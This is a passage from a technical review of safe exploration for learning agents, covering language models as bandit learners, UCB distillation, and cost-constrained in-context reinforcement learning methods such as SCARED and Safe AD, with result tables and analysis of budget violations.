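|---|---|---|
| A is safe, B has a 30% chance of being safe | 21% | 0% |
| A is safe, B has a 51% chance of being safe | 25% | 49% |
| Four equally good safe actions, B has a 30% chance of being safe | 21% | 70% |
| A is safe, exactly one of ten untested actions is safe | 90% | 90% |

With two actions, B becomes the most likely choice once its chance of being safe passes 50 per cent, far below the 95 per cent confidence that the earlier cost test requires. With four equally good safe actions, each has a 17.5 per cent chance of being the best safe one, so B is the most likely choice at 30 per cent. In the last and worst case, A is certainly safe but never the best safe action, so the model learns to give it no probability and picks among ten actions, nine of which are unsafe.

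These failures all occur because the label identifies the best safe action but not how much harm a wrong guess would do. More data and a larger network would not help, because a model that has learned its task perfectly still makes these choices.

Training records collected by experts could make such a model more careful. If the experts knew which actions were dangerous and avoided them, few trials would be a sign of high cost, and the model would learn to avoid B. But it would also learn that an action with many trials is probably safe. If it later received a record from a collector that acted carelessly or at random, it could mistake frequent use of a dangerous action for evidence of safety.

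A better design would separate safety from reward. A second output could predict whether each action's true cost is within the limit. By the same argument as before, this output would learn the probability that the action is safe, and the system could then sample only from actions that are at least 95 per cent likely to be safe. This resembles the safe versions of Thompson sampling. This threshold would rule out B in all four cases but, like every strict test for single actions, could exclude B permanently.

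The 95 per cent would also be a weaker guarantee than a confidence bound gives. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality holds with the stated probability in every task, whatever the true costs are, while the model's probability is right only on average over tasks like those in training. Suppose the model gives an action a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe, but tasks in which the action is unsafe are ten times as common, relative to the others, in deployment as in training. The action would still pass the test, although its true chance of being unsafe would be about 34 per cent.

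## Language models taught to explore by UCB

The transformers in the last two cases learned only from decision problems. A general language model such as GPT-4 learned to predict text, but it can also act as a bandit learner when a prompt describes the task.

### What models do without further training

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without further training. The main task had five buttons and 100 rounds. One button paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The prompts varied in whether they described buttons or advertisements, hinted that exploration matters, listed raw outcomes or summarized trials and averages, asked for one action or for probabilities, and allowed the model to reason in writing before answering (chain of thought).

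A hundred rounds are too few to tell good learners from bad ones by reward, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for two patterns of failure. In a suffix failure, the learner never picks the best action after a certain round, which they set at the halfway point. In a uniform-like failure, it picks all the actions almost equally often and never settles on one. They measured evenness by the least-chosen action's share of the rounds, scaled so that 1 means equal shares.

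| | Runs with a suffix failure | Evenness | Median reward (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Plain average | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

In five of ten runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half, which is called a suffix failure. Its median reward was still higher than UCB's, because in other runs it found the best button early and kept choosing it. In runs of 500 rounds, more than 60 per cent had suffix failures, and the average reward fell well below UCB's.

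Only one configuration avoided both failures on this task. It combined GPT-4 with the hint, the summary, and chain of thought, with a reminder at the end of the prompt to reason. In 40 longer runs, it had a suffix failure in 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when a raw list replaced the summary. Its choices looked more like Thompson sampling than UCB. Most comparisons between prompts used only ten runs each, so they can't reliably show which wording change mattered.

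Some of these failures were due to mistakes in summarizing past rewards. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models a raw record and asked only which action had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, especially when the record was long or the averages were close, while GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. The test involved no exploration, so its perfect score doesn't show that GPT-5-mini would try uncertain actions. On harder tasks, in which rewards depended on features that changed from round to round, even GPT-5.2 chose worse actions than a simple linear regression did.

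### UCB in the prompt, in examples and in the weights

Nie and colleagues tried to repair under-exploration with UCB itself. Their benchmark has 16 bandits with 5 or 20 actions, and two film-recommendation tasks with 10 or 30 films. In the film tasks, each round brings a new user, described in words and by five numbers that stand for the user's tastes. The true ratings are linear in those numbers, which suits LinUCB. They tested four Google models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 30 runs per setting, and taught them UCB in three ways:

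1. **Calculating for the model.** Ordinary software works out each action's average reward and exploration bonus, α√(ln t / n), and writes both into the prompt. On the A/B record with α = 1, the prompt would list 0.60 and 0.22 for A, and 0.50 and 1.08 for B. The model only has to add each pair and pick the larger sum, which is B's.
2. **Showing examples.** The prompt includes five histories of UCB at work on other tasks.
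3. **Fine-tuning.** Further training changes the model's weights so that it predicts UCB's next action. This is algorithm distillation with a language model as the student.

The score for each combination of model and method is its win rate, the share of comparisons with other combinations in which it earned significantly more reward. Ties do not count as wins.

| Win rate (%) | Flash, bandits | Pro, bandits | Flash, films | Pro, films |
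|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Plain summary | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| UCB's quantities | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| Examples, raw | 27.5 | 39.1 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Examples, with UCB's quantities | 50.2 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned, raw | 65.6 | – | 28.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned, with UCB's quantities | 28.3 | – | 89.3 | – |
| UCB or LinUCB itself | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

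(Nie and colleagues label the bandit scores of 50.2 and 28.3 as results with UCB's quantities in a table, but as results with plain summaries in the text.)

Fine-tuning worked best. Fine-tuned Flash outperformed Pro without fine-tuning on both kinds of task and came close to LinUCB on the film tasks. UCB's quantities helped a lot on the film tasks, where averages and trial counts are not an adequate summary, but on the simple bandits they were no better than a plain summary. The two Gemma models won less often with these quantities than with the raw history. Examples helped Flash but lowered Pro's score on the film tasks from 64.3 to 25.0, perhaps because they disrupted the larger model's own reasoning.

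A higher win rate does not mean that a model has started to follow UCB. On the bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, UCB had picked the best action 65 per cent of the time by round 1,000. Flash had picked it 10.7 per cent of the time with a plain summary in its prompt and 16.8 per cent with UCB's quantities, which include the exploration bonus. Random choice would give 20 per cent with five actions and 5 per cent with twenty. Flash hardly explored more when it was given the bonus. By round 100, UCB had chosen its least-chosen action 82 per cent as often as an equal split would, compared with 10 per cent for Flash with the summary and 11 per cent with the quantities.

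### How far the lesson carries over

Flash's win rate on hard bandits with twenty actions rose from 34.0 to 48.4 per cent after fine-tuning on easy bandits with five actions, and to 43.0 per cent with examples from the same easy bandits. Across all 16 bandits, Flash scored 65.6 after fine-tuning on the hardest setting and 54.5 after fine-tuning on the easiest. The film result is an easier test of transfer, because the films were the same as in training and the new users came from the same population.

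Nie and colleagues also fitted each regret curve with two parts, one that grows with a power of log T and a linear part that grows in proportion to T. A learner with a large linear part keeps losing reward at a constant rate. The fine-tuned Flash had almost no linear part, while the Gemma models had one under nearly every method.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, tested transfer to longer runs and other kinds of reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on runs of 50 rounds and tested them on runs of 300. They trained one version on worked examples that showed UCB's calculation for every action, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its choice matched UCB's. Both matched or beat UCB's regret at 300 rounds on tasks like those in training.

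A model that wrote out the UCB calculation, and had trained only on rewards of 0 or 1, made systematic arithmetic errors when rewards could be negative, and then often did not use the results. The version trained to match UCB's choices performed better under this change.

### Greedier than the teacher

Being able to calculate UCB's scores is also different from acting on them. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right action 87 per cent of the time. Even then, it took that action in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent, it took the best-scoring action among those it had already tried. (Schmied and colleagues give this last figure as 64 per cent elsewhere in the paper.)

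On their own, the 9B and 27B models tried an average of 6.5 actions over 50 rounds on ten-action bandits, mostly in the first ten rounds. The 2B model tried four. It also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its record, even when that action gave low rewards.

After reinforcement learning on the bandits' rewards, the share of actions that the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward of 1 for trying each new action raised it further, from 50 to 70 per cent. Making a model try every action once at the start helped most and brought Gemma 2 27B close to UCB. Fine-tuning on UCB's histories also brought the 2B model's regret close to UCB's.

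Chen and colleagues found that such students can go on to earn more than UCB by exploring less. Their 7B model trained to match UCB picked the best action in 85.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 80.6 per cent for UCB. But it never returned to the best action after round 150 in 9.4 per cent of runs, twice UCB's rate. With 64 runs, that is six runs against three, which is weak evidence on its own. The model's written reasoning gives better evidence, because 98 per cent of its explanations used a formula that differs from UCB's:

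average + C × √( ln(n + 1) / n ).

UCB's bonus uses the logarithm of the total number of rounds t, so an action's bonus keeps growing until the learner tries that action again. The model's version replaces t in the logarithm with the action's own number of trials n, so the bonus stays the same until the learner tries the action again.

Suppose B has had one success in four trials, A still has 60 in 100, and C is 0.5, as in Chen and colleagues' teacher. UCB scores B at 0.79 and A at 0.71, so it picks B. The model's formula also scores A at 0.71 but scores B at only 0.57, so it picks A. If A keeps averaging 0.60, its score never falls to 0.57, so the learner never tries B again.

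The training signal helps to explain this. Over 300 rounds, UCB picks the action with the highest average 95 per cent of the time and explores in the rest, so a student can earn most of the reward for imitation without exploring at all.

### What the names of the actions add

UCB ignores the names of its actions, but their meanings also affect a language model's choices. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested three newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, on bandits with three actions whose average rewards were 75, 50 and 25. When the names were random strings, Gemini and Qwen3 had about the same regret as UCB, roughly 15 per cent of the maximum. The researchers then named the worst action "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". In a clothing-recommendation task, Qwen3's regret rose to 90 per cent of the maximum and OLMo's to 100 per cent, meaning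 that OLMo picked the worst action in every round. Gemini's regret rose to only 22 per cent.

The models also explored much more when all rewards were negative, even though the differences in reward between the actions were the same. UCB's choices don't change when the same number is subtracted from every reward.

A model's knowledge of what names mean can also help. Harris and Slivkins asked models to shortlist ten films from a catalogue of 1,682, then used UCB to decide how often to try each one. Over 1,000 rounds, UCB earned about 735 units of reward with Mistral-7B's shortlists and 672 with Qwen-2.5's, compared with 570 when the ten films were chosen at random.

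The same knowledge could protect against harm. A model may have learned from its training text that a drug is toxic before anyone in the trial has taken it, which a bandit algorithm could not infer from an empty record. But the reversed labels show how badly a model can perform if it relies on a name over the observed outcomes.

### Why a greedy model is not a careful one

Given the A/B record, a greedy model picks A because A has yielded more reward, and it would still pick A if A were the dangerous option.

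Suppose that one of ten actions, like action C, has the highest reward but a cost three times the limit. A model that tries an average of 6.5 actions per run, without regard to cost, will try this dangerous action in 65 per cent of runs. After receiving the high reward, it will tend to repeat the action for the rest of the run. UCB would find the action in every run and also keep repeating it. Weak exploration therefore makes the model less likely to discover the action, but doesn't stop the model from repeating it afterwards.

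A model that tends to copy frequent actions may also repeat a harmful action if the record begins with many rounds in which someone else took it, even when the action yields low reward.

Teaching a model UCB on rewards alone makes it more willing to try things, and none of the training described here included a separate cost. Schmied and colleagues gave the model extra reward for trying untried actions, which a strict cost test forbids. An increase from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of actions tried means two more untested actions out of ten in each run. This is harmless when the actions are pressing coloured buttons, but not when some of them could delete a company's files.

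*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses "optimistic exploration" to mean something quite different from UCB, namely training a language model to produce sets of answers that are accurate as a group and follow varied lines of reasoning. A failed attempt at a benchmark problem does no damage, so the method's success on such problems is no evidence that it would be safe for a model whose attempts have real consequences.

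Subtracting cost from reward would give the model some incentive to avoid harm, but it wouldn't teach caution about actions whose cost is unknown. It might even make the models that Austin and colleagues tested try more new actions, if high costs pushed the combined score below zero. No one appears to have checked this.

### Can a prompt make a model refuse uncertain costs?

Preprint searches in October 2026 found no direct test of whether a prompt or fine-tuning can make a language model refuse an action because its cost is uncertain. The searches did not cover psychological studies that give language models gambling tasks, and those studies may contain relevant evidence. The closest work they found was *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), which treats writing as a constrained Markov decision process in which each word, or part of a word, is an action. Its method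 learns limits on harmful language from demonstrations, but the paper doesn't test whether a model avoids actions it has rarely tried.

The A/B record could be used for this test if B's average reward were raised to 0.70, so that a greedy policy would choose B, and both actions were given meaningless names. A model that is pessimistic about cost should reject B until it has been tried 47 times if the cost limit is 0.30, but accept it after 4 trials if the limit is raised to 0.80.

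The simplest prompt would state the limit and list the upper bound on each action's cost. Comparing two numbers is easier than calculating UCB's scores, and newer models would probably do it more reliably than Gemma 2 did. But Gemma's results show that a model can get the calculation right and then choose a different action from the one it implies. Under a cost limit, each time this happens, the model may exceed the limit.

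There is also little reason to leave this decision to the model. Software that can calculate the bounds for the prompt can just as easily remove B from the list of actions, which enforces the limit regardless of what the model would choose. A prompt would matter most where no one can calculate a bound, for example when an agent is about to run a command it has never used. Bandit experiments provide little evidence about that case, because the model would have to estimate the cost from general knowledge rather than a record of trials.

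## SCARED: training a transformer to stay within a cost budget

In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to learn costs from experience while keeping them within a limit, which none of the transformers described so far had to do. They released the work in September 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They describe their method, SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), as the first for safe in-context reinforcement learning. The transformer acts in many simulated tasks, and training adjusts its weights so that it earns more reward without exceeding the cost limit. It has no teacher to imitate and no labels for the best action.

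### A budget for every episode

At deployment, the model faces one new task for K episodes, and its input keeps the record of all earlier episodes in that task. Write Gₖ for the total reward in episode k, Cₖ for the total cost and d for the budget. The aim is to

maximise E[G₁ + … + G_K], subject to E[Cₖ] ≤ d for every episode k from 1 to K,

where E stands for the expected value.

Rewards add up over all the episodes, so searching for a goal in one episode can lead to more reward later. The cost budget applies to each episode separately. If the budget is 5 and the model incurs no cost in one episode, it still may not incur a cost of 10 in the next. A follow-up paper, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), uses a weaker constraint, under which only the average cost over all K episodes has to stay within the budget. With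 the same budget of 5, an agent that incurred a cost of 40 in the first of ten episodes and none afterwards would meet the weaker constraint but not the original one.

The original constraint still limits only expected cost. If a model's first episode has a cost of 0 in 90% of deployments and 40 in the other 10%, its expected cost is 4, which is within the budget of 5.

### One multiplier and a one-sided penalty

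The usual approach turns each such constraint into a penalty with its own Lagrange multiplier, which would mean one multiplier per episode. Moeini and colleagues reject this because it fixes the number of episodes in advance and gives the multipliers for late episodes fewer updates when training runs are short. On their grid task, it was also harder to tune and less stable.

A single shared multiplier λ causes a different problem. Suppose the budget is 5 and two episodes cost 9 and 1. The differences from the budget are 4 and −4, so the total penalty is zero. The model would also gain from cutting the cost of the second episode further, although that episode is already within its budget. SCARED therefore counts only overruns, and maximises

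E[G₁ + … + G_K] − λ × Σ max(0, E[Cₖ] − d), with the sum running over the episodes.

The penalty in the example is now 4λ, and cutting the second episode's cost does not change it. After each policy update, λ changes in proportion to the largest value of E[Cₖ] − d. It rises if any episode is over budget and falls if all are under, but never below zero.

In practice, training repeats the following steps:

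1. The program draws a training task and a budget at random. In the grid task, budgets range from 1 to 15.
2. The transformer plays a series of episodes in this task (50 in the grid). Its input contains the states, actions, rewards and costs so far, together with the remaining budget, which starts at d in every episode and falls with each cost.
3. The program stores the run and draws a batch of stored runs.
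4. Two further networks, called critics, learn to predict the future reward and the future cost that follow an action.
5. The policy's weights change so that it prefers actions with a high predicted reward. If the stored episode went over budget, the program first subtracts λ times the action's predicted cost.
6. The program compares the cost of the most expensive episode in each run with the budget, and adjusts λ. (The printed pseudocode resets this maximum at every episode, presumably by mistake.)

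These steps are stricter than the objective they are meant to solve, because steps 5 and 6 use each episode's actual cost rather than its expected cost. In the earlier example, where the expected cost is 4, the formula imposes no penalty, but the program would penalise every episode that cost 40. It would also keep raising λ as long as the most expensive of the 50 episodes in a run typically went over budget. Training should therefore push the average cost well below the budget.

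The multiplier starts at zero, so at first nothing discourages the model from hitting obstacles. Moeini and colleagues report about a million steps of practice on the grid task. The budget is meant to limit collisions during deployment, so the practice has to take place where collisions do no harm, such as in a simulator.

### What the theorem establishes

A fixed point is a pair of a policy and a multiplier that the updates leave unchanged. By Theorem 1, the policy in every fixed point keeps its expected cost within the budget in every episode and earns the highest return of all policies that do so. Conversely, every such optimal policy belongs to some fixed point.

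The first half has a short proof. If the update leaves λ unchanged, then either λ is zero and no episode is over budget, or λ is positive and the largest difference E[Cₖ] − d is exactly zero. In both cases the penalty is zero, so the policy's penalised score equals its return. Any other policy within the budget also has no penalty, and the policy at the fixed point has the highest penalised score, so no other policy within the budget can have a higher return.

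To keep the best policy within budget, λ has to be large enough to outweigh the extra reward from exceeding it. Suppose each unit of cost above the budget adds at most 0.5 reward. At λ = 0.3, exceeding the budget can still gain 0.2 per unit, so the best policy exceeds it and λ rises. Above 0.5, the penalty is larger than any extra reward. A finite λ is therefore enough to enforce the budget exactly, which is why the method's name refers to an exact penalty.

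The theorem assumes that expected return and cost are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, that an optimal policy exists within the budget, and that the version with separate multipliers has the same optimal value as the original problem (a "zero duality gap"). It also assumes that each update finds the best policy for the current λ, whereas training a neural network improves the policy only a little at a time.

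Moeini and colleagues do not prove that the updates reach a fixed point, and say that a full proof is beyond the scope of their work. The theorem also does not connect training tasks with test tasks, so a policy could be optimal on every training layout and still exceed the cost budget on layouts of another kind. Their conclusion that fixed points satisfy "strict safety constraints" is too strong, since the constraints limit only expected cost.

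### Five environments with hidden hazards

Moeini and colleagues built five test environments, and later work on safe in-context reinforcement learning uses versions of the same five.

SafeDarkRoom is a 9-by-9 grid with one goal and 25 obstacles. The agent starts in the centre and perceives only its own position. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. The agent can discover an obstacle only by stepping on it, but the obstacles stay in place for the whole deployment, so it can avoid that cell in later episodes.

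SafeDarkMujoco sets the same problem in a physics simulator with continuous space. The robot is a simple one called Point in one version and a car-like one called Car in the other. Both sense their own position, rotation and motion, but Moeini and colleagues removed the range sensor (lidar) that detects goals and obstacles from a distance.

In SafeVelocity, a simulated robot incurs a cost when it runs faster than a speed limit it isn't told, so the agent has to discover a single number instead of a map. The robot is either HalfCheetah, which has two legs, or Ant, which has four.

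| | SafeDarkRoom | SafeDarkMujoco (Point, Car) | SafeVelocity (HalfCheetah, Ant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the agent | Goal and obstacles | Goal and obstacles | Speed limit |
| Steps per episode, at most | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| Episodes per task | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Budgets in the test | 1 to 10 | 10 to 50 | 0 to 5 |
| How test tasks differ | Layouts shifted to the edges | Layouts shifted to the edges | New limits within the training range |

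In SafeDarkRoom and SafeDarkMujoco, goals and obstacles cluster around the centre in training and near the edges in the test. This shift is meant to make the test harder than usual by preventing the agent from reaching new goals just by blending routes it already knows, as it could if training goals lay on the black squares of a chessboard and test goals on the white squares. In the grid, a cell at a given distance from the centre has a weight in the random draw of exp(−distance/2) during training and exp(+distance/2) in the test. By this formula, just under a fifth of training goals lie in the outermost ring of cells, compared with about three fifths of test goals.

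Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test distributions separate completely as the pull towards the centre or the edge grows without limit. At the strength they use, the distributions for a single position still overlap by about half, so a whole test layout would be very unusual in training even though its individual positions would not. The speed limits are an easier test, as Moeini and colleagues acknowledge, because each new limit comes from the same range as those in training.

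### Return and cost as the record grows

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments. It did better than two methods that update their weights on each new task, and better than a transformer distilled from the histories of a safe learning algorithm. That transformer adapted more slowly on the grid and failed to adapt safely in several of the other environments.

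SCARED's standard input on the grid holds 1,500 steps, enough for all 50 episodes of 30 steps. When Moeini and colleagues cut it to 150 steps, about five full episodes, SCARED performed poorly. The agent may have hit the same obstacles again because its input no longer included the earlier collisions, which would explain the result.

Moeini and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving the values. Kwon and colleagues later ran SCARED on slightly different versions of the environments, with 100 test tasks each, and reported the following averages per episode.

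| | Range of budgets | Average budget | SCARED's return | SCARED's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1 to 15 | 8 | 0.62 | 1.66 |
| Point | 10 to 50 | 30 | – | 4.0 (from episode 3) |
| Car | 10 to 50 | 30 | about 0.9 by episode 7 | 2.95 (from episode 2) |
| HalfCheetah | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 252.75 | 1.84 |
| Ant | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 247.8 | 1.34 |

In the three tasks with obstacles, SCARED used only 10 to 21 per cent of the average budget. The strict training penalty may be partly responsible, but an agent that has found a clear route to the goal also doesn't need to use more.

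These averages don't show how often SCARED went over budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that when budgets differ between deployments, the average cost can be low even if violations are frequent or large. If SCARED had incurred a cost of 1.84 in every HalfCheetah episode, it would have gone over budget in 37 per cent of deployments.

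### Larger and smaller budgets

To check whether SCARED responds to its budget, Moeini and colleagues varied the budget at test time without changing the weights. Total return rose with the budget in all five environments. The highest episode cost also rose and stayed close to the budget. None of the other methods adjusted in this way. The distilled transformer's return on the grid, for example, fell as its budget increased.

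This is better evidence than a low average cost, because a model that ignored its budget could not produce the pattern. Moeini and colleagues conclude that nearly all episodes respected the budget. But their curves average the highest episode cost over many test tasks, and that average can be below the budget even if a few tasks went far over it. They do not report the share of episodes that went over.

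At the lowest budgets, SCARED explored very little. In Kwon and colleagues' shielding experiments, its total return on the grid stayed below 10 when the budget was near 1, compared with 50 for an agent that reached the goal in each of 50 episodes. Such a low return could occur without pessimism, because even a model that considered only average cost would have to cut its search short. If obstacles were equally likely in all 80 cells outside the centre, a search through eight unknown cells would hit 2.5 obstacles on average.

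### How SCARED treats an unknown cell

Under the same assumption, an unknown cell has a 31 per cent chance of being an obstacle. SCARED's objective depends on expected cost, so the cell counts as 0.31, between the 0 an optimistic agent would assume and the 1 a pessimistic agent would assume. The model should therefore choose a cell known to be clear over an unknown one, other things being equal, but no rule prevents it from entering unknown cells.

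A pessimistic agent would also enter unknown cells while it has at least 1 unit of budget left, because even in the worst case, one more obstacle can't take the episode over budget. In a multi-step task, the budget allows exploration much as slack does in Conservative UCB. With less than 1 unit left, a pessimistic agent would keep to cells it knows to be clear, but an agent that only has to keep its average cost within the budget could still try an unknown cell, because the cell is probably clear and other deployments may end below budget. Moeini and colleagues do not report what SCARED does in this situation, although their grid would be well suited to testing it.

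The constraint limits only the average cost, so an agent can satisfy it and still often go over budget. With a budget of 5, an agent would be allowed to enter 16 unknown cells in its first episode regardless of what it hit, because its expected cost would be exactly 5. It would go over budget in about 37 per cent of deployments. SCARED's training penalises each of those overruns, so the trained model is probably more careful than its objective requires. But the penalty depends on a single prediction from the cost critic, with no measure of uncertainty. If the critic predicts a cost of 2 for each of two actions, both get the same penalty, even if one prediction is based on thousands of similar cases and the other is a guess.

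OPLB's guarantee for linear bandits differs in that, with high probability, it holds in every round, including the first. SCARED doesn't need OPLB's linear model or known safe action, but it has no such guarantee for a new task and relies on having been trained on similar tasks.

SCARED is therefore suited to hazards that an agent can survive and learn from, such as a bump that scratches a robot. Moeini and colleagues say that their framework does not remove the risk from hazards that the cost signal leaves out, and they recommend human oversight and other safeguards.

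Kwon and colleagues' shield adds pessimism about cost to SCARED at deployment. They note that SCARED receives the remaining budget as an input but never explicitly compares it with the predicted cost of an action. The shield makes this comparison using the highest prediction from four cost critics, so disagreement among the critics raises an action's predicted cost. If the prediction exceeds the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by exp(−x). An expected overrun of 3 reduces the weight to 5 per cent of its original value, so a risky action becomes unlikely but not impossible.

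On the grid, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. With a budget near 1, total return rose from below 10 to above 40, but this was under the weaker constraint, which lets an agent exceed the budget in early episodes and make up for it later. On HalfCheetah, the shield cut cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but also reduced return by 39 per cent, possibly because its predictions were least accurate there. The shielded model also had extra training objectives that changed how it represents the task, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the pessimistic check.

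## Distilling a cautious teacher and correcting the student at deployment

SCARED learns from its own practice in simulators. Algorithm distillation can instead learn from saved histories. Moeini and colleagues tried this with Safe AD (safe algorithm distillation), the distilled transformer that SCARED outperformed. Kwon and colleagues later gave Safe AD a new teacher and added a correction that works during deployment.

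### The first teacher and its failures

Safe AD's first teacher was PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. At every step, the transformer receives the record so far and the total reward and cost still to come in the episode. In training, the program calculates both totals from the completed episode, while at deployment the user supplies targets instead.

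A budget of 10 is an upper limit, so it also allows an episode with a cost of 2. But a transformer given a cost target of 10 predicts what the teacher did in episodes that ended with a cost of 10. In the histories of a safe learning algorithm, the high-cost episodes probably come mostly from the early stages, when the teacher was also bad at the task. This may be why Safe AD's return on the grid fell as its budget rose.

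In Ant, Safe AD's cost rose and its return fell over successive episodes. In Point and Car, return improved but cost did not fall. With too little training data, Safe AD acted randomly on the shifted tasks. It also did better with short inputs than long ones, whereas SCARED needed long inputs. Moeini and colleagues suggest that the long-term effects of actions are harder to learn from a fixed dataset than from direct practice.

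Some of these failures look safe if we consider only cost. Kwon and colleagues report that this version of Safe AD never incurred cost in HalfCheetah, but its return was negative in every episode. Cost in HalfCheetah comes from breaking a speed limit, which a robot that makes no progress can't do. In Car, its cost was low, but it reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of episodes.

PPO-Lagrangian's histories show a policy that improves gradually under one fixed cost limit. They give a student no examples of how to search for a hidden goal at low cost or how to act when little of the budget remains.

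### A teacher that searches first and then exploits

Kwon and colleagues therefore wrote a teacher that demonstrates both. It uses only observations, rewards and costs that the student can also receive, and has no access to the location of the goal, the obstacles or the speed limit. It remembers the whole deployment and acts in two phases.

On the grid, now 13 by 13 cells with 50 obstacles, the teacher searches until it receives its first reward. If there is a move it has not tried from its current cell, it tries one with probability

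0.1 + 0.9 × (remaining budget / 15),

where 15 is the largest budget. Otherwise it waits, but after two waits in a row it has to try a move. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has found the goal, an expert takes over and follows the shortest known path on which the teacher has observed no cost.

In Point and Car, the search visits the points of a coarse grid over the arena. A route planner chooses the path, and a PPO controller drives the robot along it. The planner penalizes paths that pass close to a spot where the robot has already incurred a cost. The penalty is 0.3 for each small square of ground while at least half the budget remains, and 1,000 after that. The teacher may therefore cut through a known hazard to save distance while it has plenty of budget. Once the budget runs out, the robot leaves any ground known to be costly and then stands still.

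In HalfCheetah and Ant, the teacher raises the speed every 25 steps until it incurs a cost, which shows that the robot has exceeded the hidden speed limit. It then narrows the gap between the fastest speed without cost and the slowest speed with cost by trying the midpoint. If 3.0 metres per second incurred no cost and 3.5 did, it tries 3.25. As long as the remaining budget covers the cost, the teacher deliberately runs at the slowest speed known to be too fast.

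The teacher also sometimes exceeds its budget, as the next table shows. Half of the student's training histories come from a strong expert and half from a weaker one that earns about half as much after the switch.

| Share of episodes over budget | Teacher, strong expert | Teacher, weaker expert | Student (Safe AD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5.0% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Point | 11.5% | 25.8% | 13.9% |
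| Car | 12.7% | 33.4% | 20.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 12.3% | 25.6% | 12.3% |
| Ant | 7.3% | 12.5% | 35.6% |

The student's figures come from the test tasks and the teacher's from the training tasks, so the comparison is rough. On the grid, the shift towards the edges could explain much of the difference. But Ant's training and test speed limits come from the same range, and the student still goes over budget more than three times as often as the teacher. The imitation bounds did not rule out this risk, since a small error in copying a cautious teacher can cause many violations.

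The student's short input may also contribute. The teacher retains information from all 50 grid episodes, but the student's input holds only 100 steps, a little over three full episodes. If the student hit an obstacle ten episodes ago, that collision is no longer in its input and can't help it avoid the obstacle. In the two speed tasks, the input holds two full episodes out of ten. Safe AD's violation rate in Ant drops in the second episode and then climbs again, as we would expect if the evidence about the speed limit dropped out of the input. Kwon and colleagues mention no such climb in HalfCheetah, where the input is the same length, so input length can't be the whole explanation.

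### How the teacher treats places it has not visited

The new teacher is careful about costs it has already encountered but closer to optimistic about unknown ones. In Point and Car, ground where the robot has observed no cost carries no penalty, even if the robot has never been there. If the next target is 1.0 metre away over unvisited ground and 1.2 metres away over ground the robot has crossed without cost, the planner takes the shorter route as long as any budget remains. A planner pessimistic about cost would take the longer route whenever a collision could put the episode over budget.

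On the grid, running out of budget slows the teacher's search but doesn't stop it. With the full 15 units left, the teacher tries a new move at every step. With nothing left, the formula and the rule about waiting still make it try one every 2.7 steps on average, whereas a strictly pessimistic agent would try none.

The teacher comes closest to pessimism in the speed tasks. Before each increase in speed, it checks that the remaining budget covers at least 1 unit of cost plus the cost it expects to incur while slowing down again. It therefore reserves part of the budget for a bad outcome before it knows whether the new speed is too high.

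A student that copied this teacher perfectly would learn to avoid known hazards and to search less when its budget is low. But in the navigation tasks, it would not learn to prefer ground known to be clear over unknown ground.

### Fixed and varied budgets

To test whether varying the budget in training helps, Kwon and colleagues collected two sets of histories. In one, every episode starts with the largest budget. In the other, each history has its own budget, drawn evenly from 1 to 15 on the grid, 10 to 50 in Point and Car, and 0 to 15 in the speed tasks.

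To measure the variety of the training data, they divided the possible combinations of the two inputs, future reward and remaining budget, into 400 cells. Under the fixed budget, the grid histories reached 179 cells, because the remaining budget was small only after the teacher had incurred costs. With varied budgets, the histories reached all 400. The table shows how changing from fixed to varied budgets affected Safe AD, averaged over three training runs.

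| | Cells reached, fixed | Cells reached, varied | Change in final return | Change in mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 179 | 400 | +23% | −0.8 |
| Point | 40 | 40 | nearly doubled | +0.8 |
| Car | 40 | 40 | doubled | +1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 315 | 400 | +22% | −0.8 |
| Ant | 279 | 400 | +12% | +1.0 |

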